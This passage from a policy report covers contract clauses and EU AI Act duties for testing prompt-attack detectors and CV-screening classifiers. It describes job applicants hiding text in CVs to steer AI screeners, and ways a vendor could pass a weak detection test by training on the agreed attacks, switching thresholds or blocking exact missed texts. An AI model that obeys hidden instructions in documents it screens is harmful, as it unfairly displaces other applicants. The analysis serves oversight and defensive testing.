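The insurer first needs permission to attack the detector and the complete assistant, with a stated number of queries, so that the test isn't mistaken for a criminal attack. It can then ask for a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate on an agreed set of texts, and for a new test after every update.

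The insurer should also ask for a clause requiring the vendor to tell it about serious failures that other people discover. With such a clause, Copilot customers could have taken precautions while Microsoft was fixing EchoLeak. A vendor needn't reveal how an attack works before the fix is ready. It could advise customers to stop the assistant from reading external email until then.

The insurer could model its repair terms on those OpenAI sets for its own suppliers. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to track the repair of known risks within timeframes "reasonable for the severity and likelihood of the risk". OpenAI does not promise this to its own customers in its standard agreement. The insurer would do well to add a deadline in days, because the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable when a repair is urgent.

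An outside auditor can check the vendor's results without giving the insurer the model's weights or a list of its weaknesses. The contract should let the auditor choose the attacks and report poor results to the insurer. If the vendor picks the auditor, sets the questions and edits the report, the audit gives the insurer little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims.

### A clause that a weak test can satisfy

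A simple testing clause might read as follows:

> Before each new version of the detector goes live, the vendor will test it on the 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless emails that both parties have agreed on. The detector must flag at least 950 of the attacks and no more than 50 of the harmless emails. The vendor will send the insurer the results within five working days and correct any shortfall within 30 days.

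A detector can meet a contract's requirement of a 95% detection rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate while missing most kinds of attack. Suppose the agreed test set contains 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are rewordings of one old trick and the other 50 use ten different strategies. A detector that recognises only the old trick would meet the 95% requirement but miss all ten other strategies.

The vendor could also train the detector on the agreed attacks, since it has a copy of them. It could run the test at one threshold and the live service at another, or change the live threshold later without calling the result a new version. If the detector failed, the vendor could block the exact texts it had missed and pass a retest the next day. The clause also doesn't stop a failed version from going live during the 30 days allowed for repairs.

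A stronger clause would require an independent tester to keep the attacks secret and replace them for each test. The tester would use the live threshold and recent emails from the insurer, and the detector would have to reach a minimum detection rate on every attack strategy as well as overall. Any change to the model, its threshold or the text it scans would trigger a new test, and the old version would stay in service until the new one passed.

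The parties also have to allow for chance in the test results. If the contract sets a 95% minimum and the test uses 1,000 such attacks, a detector that catches 95% in the long run would fail about half the time, while one that catches 96% would pass about 95% of the time. A vendor that agrees to this minimum therefore needs a detector slightly better than 95%.

The tests described so far are static, so the insurer should add an adaptive test of the whole assistant, with perhaps 200 queries per attack and 40 hours of human work. A vendor could fairly refuse to guarantee a success rate, because the result depends on the testers' skill. But it can promise to permit the test, let the insurer see every result, and repair serious weaknesses by a fixed date. After the repairs, the testers should try new variations of the attacks that succeeded, so that blocking a few exact texts doesn't count as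 a repair.

The contract must also say what happens if the vendor breaks these promises. The insurer could ask for the right to end the contract without penalty and for a higher compensation limit, for example $1 million instead of the $60,000 it pays in annual fees. A vendor would probably charge more for accepting that risk.

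## What the law assigns: a CV-screening classifier under the EU AI Act

The contract between an employer and the vendor of its screening software doesn't protect job applicants, who aren't parties to it but can miss out on a job because of a badly tested classifier. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives both companies duties towards the public. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider", because it develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the "deployer", because it uses the system.

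Suppose a retailer buys a classifier that ranks applications and shortlists the top 50 for each job. Some applicants add text to their CVs that the software reads but a recruiter doesn't see. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a public benchmark of synthetic CVs, points out that the people being assessed supply the input.

### Hidden text in real applications

Some employers have found such text themselves. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found a hidden instruction to AI screeners in an application for a legal and compliance job. The head of another company, Zerolook, checked about a fifth of roughly 350 CVs for two engineering roles and found one attempt, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad. Zerolook rejected the applicant, who had relevant experience,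 and barred them from applying again.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence of how often applicants hide text in their CVs. The researchers searched 196,682 CVs from the recruiting platform hireEZ for text that software can extract but a reader can't see, and used a language model to judge whether each passage was hidden deliberately. They flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text listed skills, experience or similar material and gave no instructions. Most cases were therefore adversarial inputs but not prompt injections in the usual sense, although the researchers use that name for both. Applicants were already hiding such material in 2019, before language models were common in screening.

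Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks leave this uncertain. In a sample of 62,029 CVs, their main detector flagged 793, and they estimate that about 683 of these were real attempts. A second detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, found 41 more, for a total of 724, which is still fewer than the 793 flagged. The researchers also examined 100 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but up to 3% of the passed CVs, or about 1,800, could still contain some. The true share in this sample could be slightly lower than the main detector's count suggests or about three times as high.

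General-purpose detectors did badly on these CVs. In a set of 10,000 that included 100 confirmed cases, Prompt Guard caught five and PromptArmor seven. Data Sentinel caught 87, but more than 99% of its flags were wrong. A hidden list of skills reads like a visible one, so a detector that receives only the text can hardly tell them apart. A provider that added one of these detectors to its screener and tested it only with openly worded injections would miss most of the problem.

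Hidden text doesn't always help the applicant. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-promotional text that claimed no new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's rank when the candidates were similarly qualified and few others had added such text. When candidates differed more, it helped less on average but occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some types of attack moved applicants into a higher match category more than 80% of the time, and the defences tested made the screener wrongly reject more people. On a shortlist of 50, each applicant who gets in this way displaces another.

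### Why recruitment is high-risk, and from what date

The Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, such software can affect people's careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do only minor work, but never those that profile people. The retailer's classifier judges how well applicants would suit a job, so it almost certainly profiles them. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk.

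The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including the CV screener, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The provider of a CV screener probably has no duties under Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone these articles, and according to FPF (2026), the general start date of 2 August 2026 still holds for provisions without a date of their own. But the two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class don't apply to CV screeners until December 2027.

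Many screeners will remain exempt after 2 December 2027, because the duties apply to systems put on the market before that date only once their design changes significantly. Under the recitals of the Omnibus, the provider can also keep selling the unchanged model to new customers. A provider that redesigns its screener to remove a known weakness may lose the exemption, which gives it a reason to leave the weakness in place. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a classifier on new examples counts as a significant change in design. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

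### The duties in outline

| Article | Who must act | Evidence owed | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15: robustness and security | Provider, by testing before sale | Signed test reports in the technical documentation | The attacker's knowledge and number of attempts; the success rate that is acceptable |
| 13: instructions | Provider | Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and security, and known circumstances that could lower them | The measures and the test set |
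| 25: suppliers | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on information, technical access and help | How much access is enough; who tests the joined parts |
| 26: use | Deployer, by monitoring | Logs, normally kept for at least six months; warnings to the provider and authorities | Whether it must look for manipulated CVs |
| 72: monitoring after sale | Provider | A monitoring plan and an analysis of performance data | How often, and on how many applications |
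| 73: serious incidents | Provider | A report to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Whether a manipulated ranking counts |

### Article 15: an attacker of unstated strength

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate" and suit the circumstances and risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this as a duty with some element of proportionality. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, so the provider decides what counts as passing.

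The provider of a CV screener also assesses its own compliance with the Act. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use currently on the Omnibus's list for outside assessment bodies.

The provider must decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. A single applicant is a weak attacker because they normally send one CV and never see a score. But Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reports that, according to researchers at Duke University, tutorials, templates and videos were spreading the tactic. Thousands of applicants can copy a trick that seems to work, and anyone with access to a similar screener can practise on it. A provider could argue that a static test of known tricks is appropriate, while Nasr and colleagues would expect an adaptive one, and Article 15 supports either reading.

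The word "unauthorised" is also open to dispute, because the employer invited the applicant to send a CV. The sensible reading is that permission to apply doesn't include permission to deceive the software, but a provider might argue otherwise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines other legal and technical difficulties with this article.

A weak test may be enough to complete the paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A provider could answer yes after testing scanned CVs with spelling mistakes. Providers have another route to compliance if their screener also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital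 elements. If it meets that law's requirements, the authorities must also treat it as meeting the security requirements of Article 15, as far as the provider's declaration of conformity covers them.

### Article 13: what the instructions must state

The instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and security that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. A correct figure can still mislead, because it depends on which applications the provider tests. Suppose the provider adds hidden text to 200 applications that ranked just below the shortlist and 30 of them reach the top 50, an attack success rate of 15%. If it instead uses 200 applications from the bottom of the ranking, perhaps two reach the top 50, and it can report 1%. The results of Baxi and colleagues suggest that the first test is the relevant one, because hidden text works best among similar candidates.

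Accuracy is hard to define here too, because nobody knows for certain who the best 50 applicants were. A provider may measure how often the classifier agrees with recruiters' past choices, but a high score would then include agreement with their mistakes. The retailer should therefore ask how the provider chose the correct answers, which applicants it used for the attack test, and what hidden text it added.

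### Article 25: suppliers, and employers who become providers

The screener's provider may have bought a language model from one company and a detector from another. Under Article 25, the provider must agree in writing with each supplier what information, technical access and help it will receive, so that it can meet its own duties. Standard terms that promise no test results or technical help would probably not be enough. The Omnibus adds breaches of this rule to the violations that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is lower for smaller companies.

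The rule doesn't cover suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider that downloads such a detector has to test it without help from its developer. Prompt Guard would qualify for this exemption only if Meta's licence, which sets conditions on use, counts as free and open source.

An employer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

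- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the retailer moves the shortlist's cut-off within a range given in the instructions, it remains a deployer. If it retrains the classifier on its own past hiring decisions, it may well become a provider. It could most easily become one unintentionally by telling a general-purpose chatbot to rank a folder of CVs.

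The original vendor must then give the new provider technical documentation and technical access, including for testing, and tell it about known limitations and failures. But the Omnibus exempts vendors from this duty if they have clearly specified that customers must not turn their product into a high-risk system. A retailer that ignored such a notice would have to test the chatbot as a CV screener without the vendor's help.

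### Articles 26, 72 and 73: after the sale

Under Article 26, the retailer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the screener, and monitor how it works. It doesn't have to test the screener with adversarial inputs. It must ensure that input data is relevant and representative only to the extent that it controls that data, and applicants write their own CVs. If the instructions don't mention hidden text, the retailer could plausibly claim that it had no duty to look for any.

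Human oversight is important when the screener includes a detector for hidden text. Zhang and colleagues' main detector flagged 793 CVs, of which about 110 probably contained no deliberate manipulation. Decorative text and fragments left by document-conversion software caused some of these false alarms. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would turn these people away because of harmless text in their files.

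The provider must collect and analyse data on the screener's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider can see patterns across many employers, as email vendors do, but only if employers share what they find. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The Omnibus replaced a planned binding template with a voluntary one so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

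Article 73 applies only to a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A trick that puts weaker candidates on shortlists across Europe might not qualify unless it also led to unlawful discrimination. Under Article 20, the provider would still have to correct a screener that no longer met Article 15 and inform the deployers, but the public might never hear of the problem.

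Reports normally go to a national authority. If one company makes both the screener and the general-purpose model inside it, the EU's AI Office receives the reports and supervises the screener. The AI Office can order access to such a system and appoint outside experts to help check compliance, so it could commission an adversarial test that the provider never ran.

### Harmonised standards

The missing details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 may help a provider plan its tests, but it creates no such presumption unless the Commission cites that standard for this purpose.

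The standards are late, and the Omnibus cites this, along with delays in setting up national authorities, as the reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes standards as a major difficulty in implementing the Act. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, but these are of little use for a CV screener that isn't part of a regulated product.

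If the standards aren't ready by December 2027, the provider must still comply and will have to justify its own choice of tests. A standard would help most if it specified which kinds of hidden text to try, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how close to the shortlist the test applicants should be. A standard that required only "appropriate" testing would give the provider no more guidance than Article 15 does.

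### Classifiers outside the high-risk class

Most spam filters and prompt-attack detectors aren't listed in Annex III, so none of these duties apply to them as separate products. But if a detector is part of the CV screener, the screener's provider must ensure that the whole system, including the detector, meets Article 15.

Some classifiers outside the high-risk class will face a legal test sooner. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Under the recitals of the Omnibus, prompt guardrails and content classifiers are possible safeguards, and providers should allow for foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification". This describes the attacker more specifically than Article 15 does. A provider must prepare for users who reword their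 prompts, but perhaps not for someone who retrains the model.

Article 55 separately requires companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to belong to this class. The requirement has applied since August 2025 and is the Act's most explicit one for adversarial testing. It concerns dangers such as help with weapons, not whether a hidden sentence changes the order of job applicants, so a CV screener built on such a model still needs its own test.

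### Public buyers

A city council that buys the screener can add the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI to its contract. The clauses are written for public bodies, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They turn many of the Act's requirements into promises the supplier makes directly to the buyer, and they provide for audits. The parties fill in the required accuracy and security measures themselves, so the council could specify a test with hidden text and the highest attack success rate it would accept. The clauses don't settle liability or payment, which the council has to cover elsewhere in the contract.

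The clauses are especially useful for older systems. If the council buys an unchanged pre-2027 screener in 2028, the Act may not require it to meet Article 15 until August 2030, but the contract can require compliance from the first day.

### A comparison with the United States

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is the closest American counterpart to the security part of Article 15. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the Act acknowledges several of the risks NIST identifies, including data poisoning and model evasion, and attaches security and incident-reporting obligations to them. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so an American employer breaks no rule by ignoring it. However, the taxonomy describes attackers more precisely than the Act does, and a provider could use the white-box, gray-box and black-box categories in European test reports to state which kind of attacker it assumed.
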